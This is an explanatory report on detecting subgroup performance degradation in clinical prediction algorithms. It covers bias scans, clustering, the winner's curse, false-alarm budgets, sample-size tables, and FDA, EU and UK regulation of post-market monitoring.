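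Giobergia and colleagues also applied the method to a spam filter trained on the oldest third of 33,716 emails from Enron and from spammers. The share of genuine emails that the filter blocked did not rise overall, but among those containing "date" or "schedule" it rose from almost zero to over 80%. The researchers read these emails and found that Enron had begun sending automatic internal messages with those words after the filter's training data ended. Nobody had planted this fault, so there is no true group to check the result against, but the cause they found makes it convincing.

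### Scan statistics

A scan statistic is the most extreme value found by searching many places. In the 1960s, statisticians slid a fixed-length window along a series of events, noted the densest stretch, and compared it with what evenly spread events would produce (*Efficient Regression Models for Scan Statistics*, 2026). Disease surveillance researchers later used the idea to look for places and data streams that suggested an outbreak (*Post-discovery Analysis of Anomalous Subsets*, 2021).

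Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, turned the scan on prediction errors. Their method assumes that, if an algorithm is right, a patient with a predicted risk $\hat p$ has the outcome with odds $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$. For each group $S$ it asks whether multiplying all those odds by one factor $q$ fits the outcomes better:

$$\text{score}(S) = \max_q \sum_{i\in S}\Big[y_i\log q - \log\big(1+(q-1)\,\hat p_i\big)\Big],$$

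where $y_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ had the outcome. If an algorithm gives 100 dialysis patients a 15% risk each and 25 of them return to hospital, the best $q$ is 1.89 and the score is 3.4.

Four attributes with five values each already define about a million groups, because a group can include any set of values for each attribute. The program avoids scoring them all by changing one attribute at a time. It finds the best set of age bands while holding the wards, sexes and diagnoses fixed, then finds the best set of wards while holding the others fixed, and continues in this way until the score stops rising. A mathematical property of the score lets the program sort each attribute's values and check only a few sets of them. The search can stop at a group that no change to a single attribute would improve, even if a better group exists, so the program restarts from several random points, as *Insufficiently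 Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) explains.

For a group named in advance, a score of 3.4 would be strong evidence that the algorithm is inaccurate, since an accurate one would produce a score that high only 0.6% of the time. But among 100 separate groups of that size, there is a 46% chance that at least one scores that high even if the algorithm is accurate. Zhang and Neill therefore simulate outcomes from the predicted risks, run the whole search on each simulated dataset, and compare the real top score with the top scores from the simulations. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) uses the same comparison with a permutation test.

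The main test on real data used COMPAS, American software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Among 1,215 defendants with more than five earlier offences, the predicted reoffending rate was 60% and the actual rate 72%. After correcting for the number of earlier offences, the scan found another group, 202 women charged with misdemeanours who had COMPAS scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. Their predicted rate was 38% and their actual rate 21%. There is no obvious reason why the software would overestimate risk at scores of 3 and 6 but not at 4 and 5. The search probably dropped the scores at which, by chance, more women had reoffended.

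### When each outcome costs money

A hospital can check predictions of readmission against its own records, but checking software that reads X-rays may require a radiologist to look at every image. *An Efficient Framework for Monitoring Subgroup Performance of Machine Learning Systems* (Ha, 2022) proposes Bayesian optimisation as a way to find the worst-performing group without paying to label cases in every group. The hospital labels cases from a few groups and fits a statistical model that estimates performance in the others, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. It then labels cases from the group most likely to perform worse than the worst found so far, updates the model, and repeats until the money runs out.

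The method found the worst group in census data after about 100 group evaluations, and in bicycle-rental data after 50 to 70, much sooner than random or exhaustive search. At 80 labels per group, 100 evaluations would still require 8,000 labels. The method also doesn't test whether the worst group is worse than chance alone would produce. It searches for low performance instead of a fall in performance, so a hospital would have to run it on differences from each group's starting level.

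### Groups that no attribute describes

Listing and scanning can only propose groups defined by the recorded attributes. In a 2025 evaluation on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, Bissoto and colleagues instead used a clustering program to form the groups. A general-purpose image model, CLIP, turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar lists. The program sorts the images into 15 clusters using both those numbers and the predictions of the software under test. A setting controls how much the predictions count.

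The program doesn't use the true diagnoses. It also learns the clusters on one set of images and then assigns new images to them, so errors on the new images don't affect which cluster each one is assigned to. This removes one source of exaggeration, but anyone who reports the worst of 15 clusters is still choosing it because of its result.

In the skin images, one cluster of 738 lesions had an accuracy of 5%. Only 17 of the lesions were malignant, so the software must have wrongly called almost all of the other 721 malignant. The program had grouped false alarms, as it did in the chest X-ray cluster where nearly every prediction was positive. The clusters matched the size and colour of the lesions well but recorded sex poorly.

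Bissoto and colleagues applied a stricter analysis to the chest X-rays in 2026, comparing each cluster with all other images and correcting for the number of comparisons. Sensitivity differed significantly in seven of the 15 clusters. In one cluster associated with men of high body mass index, sensitivity was 10%, with a margin of ten percentage points either way.

They then replaced CLIP with a version trained on medical images and text. The gaps in performance were about as large as before, but the groups were different. Four of the new clusters were associated with lung disease, compared with none of the old ones. A cluster of older patients appeared, and the link with body mass index disappeared. So the evidence that the software performs unevenly is stronger than the evidence for any particular description of the patients it fails.

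### The worst of 100 groups

Suppose a hospital divides its patients into 100 separate groups of 80, and the algorithm's true error rate is 15% in every group and has not changed. Each group will have 12 errors on average, but some will have more by chance. The group with the most errors will have 20.6 on average, an error rate of 26%. That is about as high as in the dialysis example, where a real fault raised the rate from 15% to 25%.

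| Number of groups, all with a true error rate of 15% | Average rate in the worst group, 80 patients each | Average rate in the worst group, 800 patients each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 10 | 21% | 17% |
| 100 | 26% | 18% |

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives the example of researchers who pick the demographic group that benefits most from a treatment. The group's measured benefit is biased upwards because luck is part of why it ranked first, and the usual measures of uncertainty don't account for the selection. In the hospital's case, 21 errors among 80 patients give a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 36%, which excludes the true rate. A result that bad has a probability of 0.6% for a group named in advance, but 47% for the worst of 100 groups.

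If the error rate really has risen to 25% in one of the groups, that group has the most errors, with no ties, only about 40% of the time. When it does, its measured rate averages 29%, so a 10-point rise looks like a 14-point rise. Otherwise, the hospital would investigate a group whose error rate had not risen, or have to choose between tied groups.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated a similar situation, with 100 groups of 50 people and a true accuracy of 80% in each. By the normal approximation, the gap between the best and worst groups would average 28 points, even though the true gap is zero. They ran the simulation 1,000 times and computed a standard 95% interval for the variance between groups each time, and none of the intervals contained the true value.

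Their remedy starts by subtracting the variance that chance alone would produce. In the hospital's example that is 0.15 × 0.85 / 80, a standard deviation of about four percentage points around 15%. If the 100 measured rates also vary by about four points, they contain no evidence of any difference between groups, however bad the worst one looks. A refined version also allows for the extra noise in the intervals themselves, and its intervals included the true value 93% to 99.7% of the time. In real census data, the share of high earners detected appeared to differ by age group and by race, but the differences were no longer significant after the correction.

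*Valuing Winners* (2026) found in simulations of randomised experiments that the exaggeration is largest for small groups and when candidates are nearly tied. When one candidate is clearly ahead, a correction makes little difference and can add error. Zhang and Neill saw the exaggeration in their own results when they searched one half of a dataset for groups and checked those groups in the other half. There, the errors went in the same direction but were smaller.

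### Libra and Gemini

Medicine's standard warning about such searches comes from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. Within a month, 804 of the 8,587 patients given aspirin had died of vascular causes, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 given placebo. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) describes how the researchers then divided the patients by star sign and combined the signs with the least promising results.

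| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |

Aspirin appeared useless for people born under Libra or Gemini and to halve mortality for Capricorns. If aspirin worked equally well for everybody, a result as poor as the one for Libra and Gemini would occur less than 1% of the time for two signs named in advance. But the researchers had chosen this pair because its result was bad, and there are 66 possible pairs of signs.

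A table from CTSU, the Oxford unit that ran the trial, gives a second example. In ISIS-1, which tested the heart drug atenolol, deaths in the first two days fell by 30% overall and by 71% among people born under Leo. Over the first eight days, the only star sign with a significant benefit was Scorpio. A group that changes when the outcome window shifts by a few days is probably a product of chance. A hospital can check for this by repeating its search with a different window, such as returns within 14 days instead of 30.

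Nobody has a reason to expect aspirin to work differently for Libras, but a fault in a laboratory feed or a billing code does affect particular patients. A hospital whose search finds excess errors among dialysis patients should therefore take that finding more seriously than a difference between star signs, though it should still expect the size of the excess to be exaggerated.

### Borders drawn by luck

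Even when a search finds the right patients, it can easily set the boundary of the group in the wrong place. Suppose a hospital has 80 dialysis patients, and the error rate has risen to 25% for all of them. The search tries to narrow the group using 20 yes-or-no attributes that have nothing to do with the fault, each of which splits the patients in half. The most uneven split will typically show, by chance, an error rate of about 35% in one half and 15% in the other.

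The fault appears to affect only one half, for instance dialysis patients who live alone. If the hospital corrected the algorithm only for them, the other half of the affected patients would keep getting wrong predictions. The same process probably explains why subsets of the blurred photographs ranked above the full group.

A penalty for complicated descriptions reduces the problem. Zhang and Neill subtracted points for each attribute in a group's definition. One group's score fell from 28.6 to 24.5, but its definition shrank from four attributes to two, male and under 25.

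### Correcting the estimate without new patients

*Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (León and Anderson, 2026) describes two safeguards for clinical trials, both using only the data already collected. One is a screen that randomly splits a candidate group in half many times and keeps the group only if both halves show the effect in, for example, 90% of the splits.

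Both halves come from the same patients who made the group look bad, so this check does not replicate the finding. By León and Anderson's formula, a group with 21 errors among 80 patients would have an error rate above 15% in both halves in about 98% of splits, so it would almost always pass, even if the 21 errors were due to chance.

The other safeguard estimates the exaggeration and subtracts it. The program makes small random changes to the results for all candidate groups, as if it had drawn a different sample of patients, and selects the top group again. It repeats this thousands of times, records how much the random changes added to the selected group's result each time, and subtracts the average from the result of the group it originally selected. This correction works only if the program selects groups by the same figure that the researchers report. It would not fit, for example,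 if the program picked a group by its average predicted residual and the hospital then reported the group's error rate.

León and Anderson show that this removes most of the winner's curse. When all the groups are really the same, their formula implies that it removes about 71% of the exaggeration. In the example of 100 groups, an apparent rise of 11 points would shrink to about three, when the true rise is zero. Zrnic and Fithian's method gives valid intervals for the winning group even when the candidate groups overlap. Neither method makes it more likely that the hospital has picked the right group.

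### How well found groups matched the true ones

When researchers planted the fault themselves, they could compare the group a search proposed with the group actually affected. The clearest figures come from a test of the bias scan in which Zhang and Neill altered 100 records spread over eight related combinations of attributes. They compared the scan with lasso regression, a standard method that picks out the few combinations that best predict the errors.

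| Method | Planted fault | What the method recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Bias scan | 100 records in eight combinations | 75% of the affected records; 80% of the proposed group was affected |
| Lasso regression | the same | 35% of the affected records; 45% of the proposed group was affected |
| DriftInspector | 7.5% of face photographs | the true group in 17th place, or second without near-duplicates |
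| Clustering | two artificial marks on chest X-rays | separate clusters for every combination of marks |

The overlap formula for mismatched groups multiplies the two percentages, which gives the bias scan an efficiency of about 0.60. Monitoring the group it proposed would therefore take about 1.7 times as many patients as monitoring the true one. The lasso's efficiency is 0.16. The lasso was better at detecting a fault concentrated in one combination of two or three attributes, so the scan's advantage depends on the fault being spread out.

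In one of the runs with artificial marks, the clustering program produced a cluster that matched none of the planted groups. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that unknown features of the original X-rays also affect performance. That may be right, but nobody can check it, and a hospital looking at real data could not tell such a cluster from the others.

All these faults were large. The bias scan's planted error raised a true risk of 15% to 44%, and the marks were meant to have a strong effect. SHIFT was tested on smaller changes and recovered the true group with an accuracy of 42% to 74%. For a ten-point rise in a small group, a search would probably match the true group less closely than any in the table.

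### Confirming on later patients

The safest course is to treat the proposed group as a hypothesis. Before seeing any new outcomes, the hospital writes down who belongs to the group, which figure it expects to be worse and by how much. It then tests that one prediction on patients whose data were not used in the search. Peto similarly advises that in trials, a single subgroup analysis specified beforehand with its expected direction deserves more trust than others, but that a protocol listing several can still mislead. The hospital can test a cluster in the same way even if nobody can describe it, because the program can assign new patients to it.

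A single test needs no correction for the thousands of groups the search considered. To confirm a ten-point rise with 80% power, the hospital needs 79 members of the group. It could instead test the five worst groups. In the example of 100 groups, this raises the chance of including the affected group from about 40% to nearly 75%, but a Bonferroni correction for five tests raises the number needed to 128 members of each group.

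| Group's share of patients | Weeks to confirm one candidate | Weeks to confirm with five candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 13 |
| 5% | 16 | 26 |
| 2% | 40 | 64 |
| 1% | 79 | 128 |

The table again assumes 100 outcomes a week. Patients who have gone home but are still within their 30 days can count towards the total, because their outcomes were unknown when the search ran. Leaving them out would add a month to the wait.

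If the hospital plans its test around the search's estimate, the test will be too small. Forty members would seem to be enough to detect the 14-point rise that the search reports on average. But if the true rise is ten points, a test with 40 members has only 55% power, and the hospital would dismiss a real fault almost half the time. It should plan for the smallest rise that would matter to patients.

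If 40% of proposed groups are truly affected, about 91% of those that pass the confirmation test will be. Waiting for the test result leads to about eight extra wrong predictions, whether the group is common or rare, because the test needs 79 members either way. That might be acceptable if the errors are missed readmissions, but not if they are missed cancers.

Bissoto and colleagues therefore recommend sending patients in the suspect group to a specialist for review and tracking their results separately, even before the cause is known. If the group was flagged by mistake, this takes up specialists' time but does little other harm. Retraining the algorithm for the group is harder to undo, and the evidence for it is weaker. When the researchers retrained their X-ray software to do better on a cluster that contained many pacemakers, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity)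 on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had labels for pacemakers, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

Looking for a cause can be much faster than waiting for data from more patients, particularly when the group is rare. If the laboratory changed how it reports a blood test, a technician can compare the laboratory's values with those the algorithm received and find the fault in an afternoon, even if the group makes up only 1% of patients. Finding the cause also helps correct the definition of the affected group. The search may have identified dialysis patients who live alone, but the changed report affects everyone whose sample went through that laboratory, and the hospital can fix the data feed for all of them.

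## Which groups should be named, and what do regulators ask for?

Once a hospital traces a fault to its cause, it can tell which patients the fault affected. But a monitoring plan has to name groups before anyone knows the cause, so the hospital needs reasons to expect problems in some groups more than in others.

### Reasons to name a group

One reason to name a group is that the model performed poorly for it at acceptance. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) tested two models that predict death in intensive care. Both underestimated deaths among the heart patients they rated most at risk. In the tenth of heart patients with the highest scores, a random forest predicted that 45% would die, and 54% did. Logistic regression, a simpler method, predicted 25% for its top tenth, and 40% died. These errors leave little room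 for further error, so the models are worth watching closely for this group.

The hospital should measure such a group's starting error rate again on new patients. Because of the winner's curse, the recorded rate is probably too high, which makes the chart too lenient. If dialysis patients showed a 21% error rate at acceptance when the true rate was 15%, a later rise to 25% would look like an increase of four percentage points instead of ten, and detecting it would take about six times as many patients.

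Severity of harm is another reason to name a group. A wrong score may waste a nursing visit in one group and leave an infection untreated in another. The hospital can give the second group a smaller tolerance or a larger share of its false-alarm budget. It also has to choose the right measure to chart. In the chest X-ray data of Bissoto and colleagues, the software's accuracy was lower for Black patients than for all patients (0.83 against 0.87), but its sensitivity was higher (0.60 against 0.47). It missed a smaller share of Black patients' enlarged hearts but more often flagged hearts that were not enlarged. Whether Black patients were worse served depends on which mistake does more harm.

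Laws against discrimination protect patients on grounds such as race, sex, age and disability, and a hospital may need to show how an algorithm performs for these groups even if a future fault is unlikely to affect exactly these groups. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) offers hospital leaders a checklist for auditing equity before a purchase, sample contract clauses, and a tiered approach for small and safety-net hospitals. The evidence behind these tools is most extensive for bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups. A hospital that named only the groups with published evidence would therefore leave out some that nobody has studied.

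Groups defined by a technical cause often match the affected patients best. If a scanner gets a faulty update, the affected group is everyone scanned on that machine since the update, and the hospital knows who they are and when the update happened. In the chest X-ray study, sensitivity was 0.59 for images taken from back to front and 0.46 for those taken from front to back, a much larger difference than between men (0.48) and women (0.46). The record also usually includes the scanner, site, laboratory and software version.

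A hospital can add technical groups during monitoring. When the laboratory announces a new way of reporting a blood test, the hospital can define a group of patients whose samples the laboratory will process from that day on. The group still counts as pre-specified because nobody has seen its outcomes. The plan only needs to set aside some of the false-alarm budget for such tests.

### Broad groups and combinations

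Outcomes accumulate quickly in a broad group, but the group may dilute the fault, while a narrow group may miss part of it, as the overlap formula showed. Groups become narrow quickly as attributes are combined. Suppose the record holds ten attributes, each with three equally common values, and the hospital allows a 2% chance of a false alarm across the whole list. The table shows how long it takes to detect a ten-point rise in one group on each list, at 100 outcomes a week.

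| Groups on the list | Number of groups | Where the fault lies | Members needed | Patients needed | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 30 | one value (33% of patients) | about 210 | about 630 | 6 |
| Also pairs | 435 | one pair (11%) | about 290 | about 2,590 | 26 |
| Also triples | 3,675 | one triple (3.7%) | about 350 | about 9,500 | 95 |

A longer list of groups requires a stricter limit, which raises the number of members needed by about two thirds. Most of the extra wait comes from the small size of the groups.

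Adu Bonsu's study, which had 50,650 test patients, had the same problem. Three quarters of the groups defined by one attribute were large enough for a reliable comparison of the two models, but only 31% of those defined by two attributes and none of those defined by three were. A short list of combinations chosen for specific reasons, such as dialysis patients at the site with the new analyser, is more useful than a list of every possible combination.

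### Attributes that nobody records

The recorded attributes left some performance differences in the chest X-ray data unexplained. Two clusters were both described as images with support devices such as tubes and lines, but the software's sensitivity was 39% in one and 15% in the other. The 39% figure has a margin of error of 18 points either way, so the true difference could be much smaller.

A hospital can sometimes monitor a substitute for a group it doesn't record. Suppose an algorithm fails for patients who live alone, 20% of the total, and the hospital doesn't record who lives alone. A blank next-of-kin field might mark half of them and 10% of everyone else. Monitoring patients with a blank field would have an efficiency of 0.28, compared with 0.20 for monitoring all patients, so the substitute barely helps. It would help more if fewer other patients had blank fields. The hospital could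 also start asking patients whether they live alone, but it would have no starting level for that group until enough outcomes had come in.

Even recorded attributes can mean different things in different places. Adu Bonsu grouped patients by how many other illnesses they had, but one database had a weighted index based on diagnosis codes and the other had a plain count of eight conditions. Patients in the "1–2" band at one hospital were therefore not comparable with those in the same band at another. A plan should define each group by the exact codes or fields that put a patient in it.

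### Groups too small to trigger an alarm

If a 2% chance of a false alarm is split equally among ten named groups, each group's limit is 0.2%. At a normal error rate of 15%, a group with three patients can never trigger an alarm, because even three wrong predictions out of three would happen by chance 0.34% of the time, which is above the limit.

Somewhat larger groups can trigger an alarm but rarely do, even when the algorithm gets worse. At 100 discharges a week, a group that makes up 1% of patients has 52 members a year. An alarm requires at least 17 wrong predictions among them, and the chance of that is only 13% if the true error rate rises from 15% to 25%. To detect such a rise within a year with 80% power, the group must make up at least 3.4% of patients. For a smaller group, the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that the algorithm is working well.

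Clinicians can instead read the record for each wrong prediction and look for a common cause. This is feasible because there would normally be only about eight wrong predictions a year among 52 patients.

Hospitals can also pool their data, which speeds up detection of faults they share but slows detection of faults at a single hospital. If ten similar hospitals monitor their dialysis patients together and a software update affects all of them, the pooled chart detects the fault ten times as fast as one hospital could alone. If the fault is in one hospital's laboratory, the pooled chart takes ten times as long to detect it as that hospital's own chart would, because nine tenths of the patients are unaffected.

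Shrinkage, which Adu Bonsu uses for small groups, is a statistical alternative that pulls each group's estimate towards the average of similar groups. This reduces exaggerated results, but it would also make a real fault in one small group look milder.

### A ranking of 158 groups

Adu Bonsu tried to replace judgement with a score. The two models learned from 39,046 intensive-care admissions in MIMIC-IV. The test data came from MIMIC-IV and from a second database covering 208 US hospitals, and the study listed 158 groups in advance, defined by age, sex, race, other illnesses, diagnosis and some of their combinations. Each group's score is

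$$V = 0.25\,D + 0.25\,S + 0.5\,D\,S, \qquad D = \frac{|\Delta\text{AUC}|}{0.30}, \qquad S = 1 - e^{-3\pi}.$$

Here $\Delta\text{AUC}$ is the difference in AUC between the two models within the group, and $\pi$ is the share of the group's patients who died. A group in which the models differ by 0.05 and 10% of patients die scores 0.13. The score therefore measures how much the two models disagree and how ill the patients are. It does not measure degradation, because two models can agree while both are wrong.

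To count as high priority, a group had to score above 0.25 and have an AUC difference above 0.05, both by more than chance would explain. No group qualified, before or after correction for the number of groups. The highest score, 0.307, belonged to heart patients aged 80 or over, but with 581 patients its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.218 to 0.397. Nine groups had an AUC difference reliably above 0.05. Eight consisted of heart patients, and only the group of all 3,386 heart patients was large enough for the result to be dependable.

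The choice of models had a large effect. When Adu Bonsu compared five models instead of two, 67 of the 158 groups had at least one pair of models that differed by more than the 0.05 floor. The ranking was also unstable. Groups that scored high in the test data did not tend to have large AUC differences in a separate validation set (the rank correlation was 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement). The comparison is slightly unfair because the score also depends on death rates and the AUC difference does not. Still, with a correlation so close to zero, a hospital has little reason to pick groups from the top of the list.

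For 145 of the 208 hospitals, those with at least 50 patients in the test data, Adu Bonsu also calculated a score for the hospital's own patients. The scores ranged from 0.032 to 0.394, and the paper concludes that each hospital should run its own audit. The range is weak evidence that the models behave differently from one hospital to another, for two reasons:

- Death rates alone move the score. If the models agreed perfectly, a hospital where 4.6% of patients died would score 0.032, and one where 20% died would score 0.113.
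- Small hospitals give noisy results. With 50 patients and five deaths, the standard error of an AUC is about 0.12. A difference of 0.2 between two models could arise by chance, and it would give a score of about 0.32.

In a simulation with 25 patients per group and no true difference between the models, the procedure still reported a difference in 61% of runs. Auditing each hospital separately is still sensible, because laboratories, billing codes and scanners differ between hospitals, but the audits need far more than 50 patients.

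### Dividing a 5% error budget

A plan can combine overall monitoring, a list of named groups and a search for groups nobody named. Suppose the hospital allows a 5% chance of any false alarm and gives 2% to overall monitoring, 2% to ten named groups together and 1% to the search. As with the Bonferroni correction, the chance of any false alarm cannot exceed 5%, however much the groups overlap.

In the running example, dialysis patients make up a tenth of all patients, and their error rate rises from 15% to 25%. The formula from the dilution argument gives these sample sizes for 80% power, with no tolerance and a single test in each part.

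| Part of the plan | Budget | Limit for each test | Rise to detect | Group members needed | Patients needed | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall monitoring | 2% | 2% | 1 point | | about 10,700 | 107 |
| Ten named groups, including dialysis | 2% | 0.2% | 10 points | 176 | about 1,760 | 18 |
| Search that finds the right group | 1% | 1% | 10 points | 128 | about 1,280, plus those used for learning | 13, plus learning |

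For overall monitoring, for example, the two $z$ values are 2.054 and 0.842. The square of their sum is 8.39, which gives 8.39 × 0.1275 / 0.01², or about 10,700 patients. If the hospital uses as many patients for learning as for testing, the search needs about 2,560 patients, or 26 weeks. All three parts use the same patients, so their waiting times overlap, and monitoring the named groups raises the alarm first.

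The next table shows how many patients each part needs if the hospital changes its share of the budget.

| Share of the budget | Overall monitoring | Ten named groups | Search (testing only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12,800 | 1,970 | 1,280 |
| 2% | 10,700 | 1,760 | 1,070 |
| 3% | 9,450 | 1,640 | 950 |
| 4% | 8,570 | 1,560 | 860 |

Moving one point of the budget from overall monitoring to the named groups brings their alarm forward by about a week and delays the overall alarm by 21 weeks. The delay matters little in the dialysis example, where the overall alarm would come far too late anyway. The hospital's choice of groups generally affects the waiting times much more than how it divides the budget. For example, if the best match on the list were the kidney clinic, with an efficiency of 0.25, the named groups would need about 7,060 patients instead of 1,760.

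A different division would be better in some circumstances:

- A hospital that mainly fears faults affecting everyone, such as a bad software update, should give more to overall monitoring. If the error rate rose by three points for all patients, overall monitoring would detect it after about 1,190 patients with 2% of the budget and about 950 with 4%. A named group holding a tenth of patients would need 19,600.
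- If validation gave a strong reason to worry about dialysis patients, the hospital could give them half of the 2% for named groups. They would then need 1,280 patients instead of 1,760, which saves about five weeks. The other nine groups would each wait about two weeks longer.
- A hospital with few patients, or with a list it trusts, could drop the search. The 1% it saves would speed up the named groups by only about a week, so the main gain is in staff time.
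- A hospital with little idea where trouble will start should keep the search and perhaps enlarge its share. If the kidney clinic were the best match on the list, a search with an even split would be faster whenever the group it proposed had an efficiency above 0.36.

When a named group matches the affected patients exactly, overall monitoring detects the fault first only if the fault affects more than about 60% of patients. Overall monitoring is still worth including, because the hospital cannot be sure that a named group will match.

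The plan must fix the date or patient count for each test. If the hospital wants to look every month, it has to spread each part's share over the months, and every test needs more patients. The 1% for the search could also cover known technical changes. Five tests at 0.2% each would have the same limit as the named groups, so if a faulty scanner took a quarter of all images, its test would detect a ten-point rise after about 700 images.

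### United States

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what manufacturers should include in an application to sell a medical device that uses AI. It recommends that they report performance for subgroups as well as overall. The subgroups can be defined by patient characteristics, such as age, sex and race, or by clinical site and equipment. The draft also encourages manufacturers to plan how they will monitor performance after sale, but leaves the choice of groups and alarm limits to them.

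FDA guidance is not binding, even when final. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance was still on the agency's list of priorities for fiscal year 2027, which suggests that the draft is unfinished.

A related FDA document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is already final. It first came out in December 2024, and the current version dates from August 2025. A manufacturer that expects to update its algorithm can describe the changes in its application, along with the tests each new version must pass, and then make those changes without applying again. Manufacturers therefore benefit from stating an analysis in advance, and they could write named groups into the tests. But the plan covers changes the manufacturer makes on purpose, not outside changes such as a laboratory's new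 reporting format.

The FDA's work on performance in real use is at an earlier stage. In November 2026 the head of ECRI, a US nonprofit, said the organization had received an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in hospitals over time. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part and that its head gave no timetable or contract value. ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI. These reports could reveal a fault that affects a group nobody named, but only if a clinician notices a pattern in individual cases. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to monitor devices that use generative AI once they are on the market.

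Manufacturers publish little that would help a hospital choose groups or set starting levels. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review that found fewer than 4% of FDA-approved AI devices gave information on race or ethnicity, fewer than 19% on age groups and fewer than 1% on socioeconomic factors. Lunde (2026) examined all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and the studies behind the devices often had limited subgroup analyses. A hospital will therefore usually have to measure the starting levels itself.

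### European Union

The Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. Under Article 83, a manufacturer must run a surveillance system that actively collects and analyses data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its life. Article 84 requires a written plan for this. Neither article mentions patient subgroups, so a manufacturer that tracks only overall performance can satisfy their wording.

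The regulation is more specific about stating methods beforehand. The annex on the plan's contents requires suitable indicators and threshold values. Article 88, which covers reports of rising numbers of incidents, requires the manufacturer to specify in the plan how it will decide that a rise is statistically significant and over what period. This is the nearest any of these rules comes to addressing false alarms, but it does not specify how strict the test must be or how to handle testing many groups or testing repeatedly. It also concerns incidents, and staff may never report a wrongly low readmission score as one.

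Article 72 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a second duty for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices. The provider must have a plan for collecting performance data throughout the system's life and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. One of those requirements is that the technical documentation state the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used, so a provider that named groups there would have a reason to keep checking them. The Act does not explain how to choose the groups, or what to do if the system fails for patients outside them.

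As adopted, the Act would have applied to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest. The Act also required the Commission to issue a binding template for the monitoring plan, which could have settled how to choose groups and limit false alarms. The same proposal would replace the template with guidance.

### United Kingdom

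Manufacturers in the UK already have a legal duty to monitor their medical devices, including AI software, after sale (MHRA, 2025). The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates these devices. In September 2026 an independent commission proposed a new framework in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). Its chairs write in the foreword that AI in healthcare should be judged by its effect on everyone, not only the majority, and that every recommendation should be read with that in mind.

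According to the trade publication HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission wants regulators to treat health equity as a critical part of safety and performance. It calls for more regular performance reports, a process for manufacturers to report degradation, and fines for those that break the law. It also recommends that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers set out who is responsible for which risks. HTN's summary does not mention wrongly chosen groups or false alarms from running many tests.

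In October the government accepted all 44 recommendations, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The recommendations still have to be turned into rules. On the same day the MHRA opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing regulatory approaches with manufacturers. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) says this phase will focus on surveillance after sale. That would make it a good setting for trying out group lists and alarm limits on real devices.

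Until regulators say more, a hospital can use its contracts to get the information that a good list of groups depends on. It can require the manufacturer to report the algorithm's starting performance in each named group, with the number of patients behind each figure, and to give notice of every software update before it takes effect. With that notice, the hospital can name the affected patients as a group before it has seen any of their outcomes.
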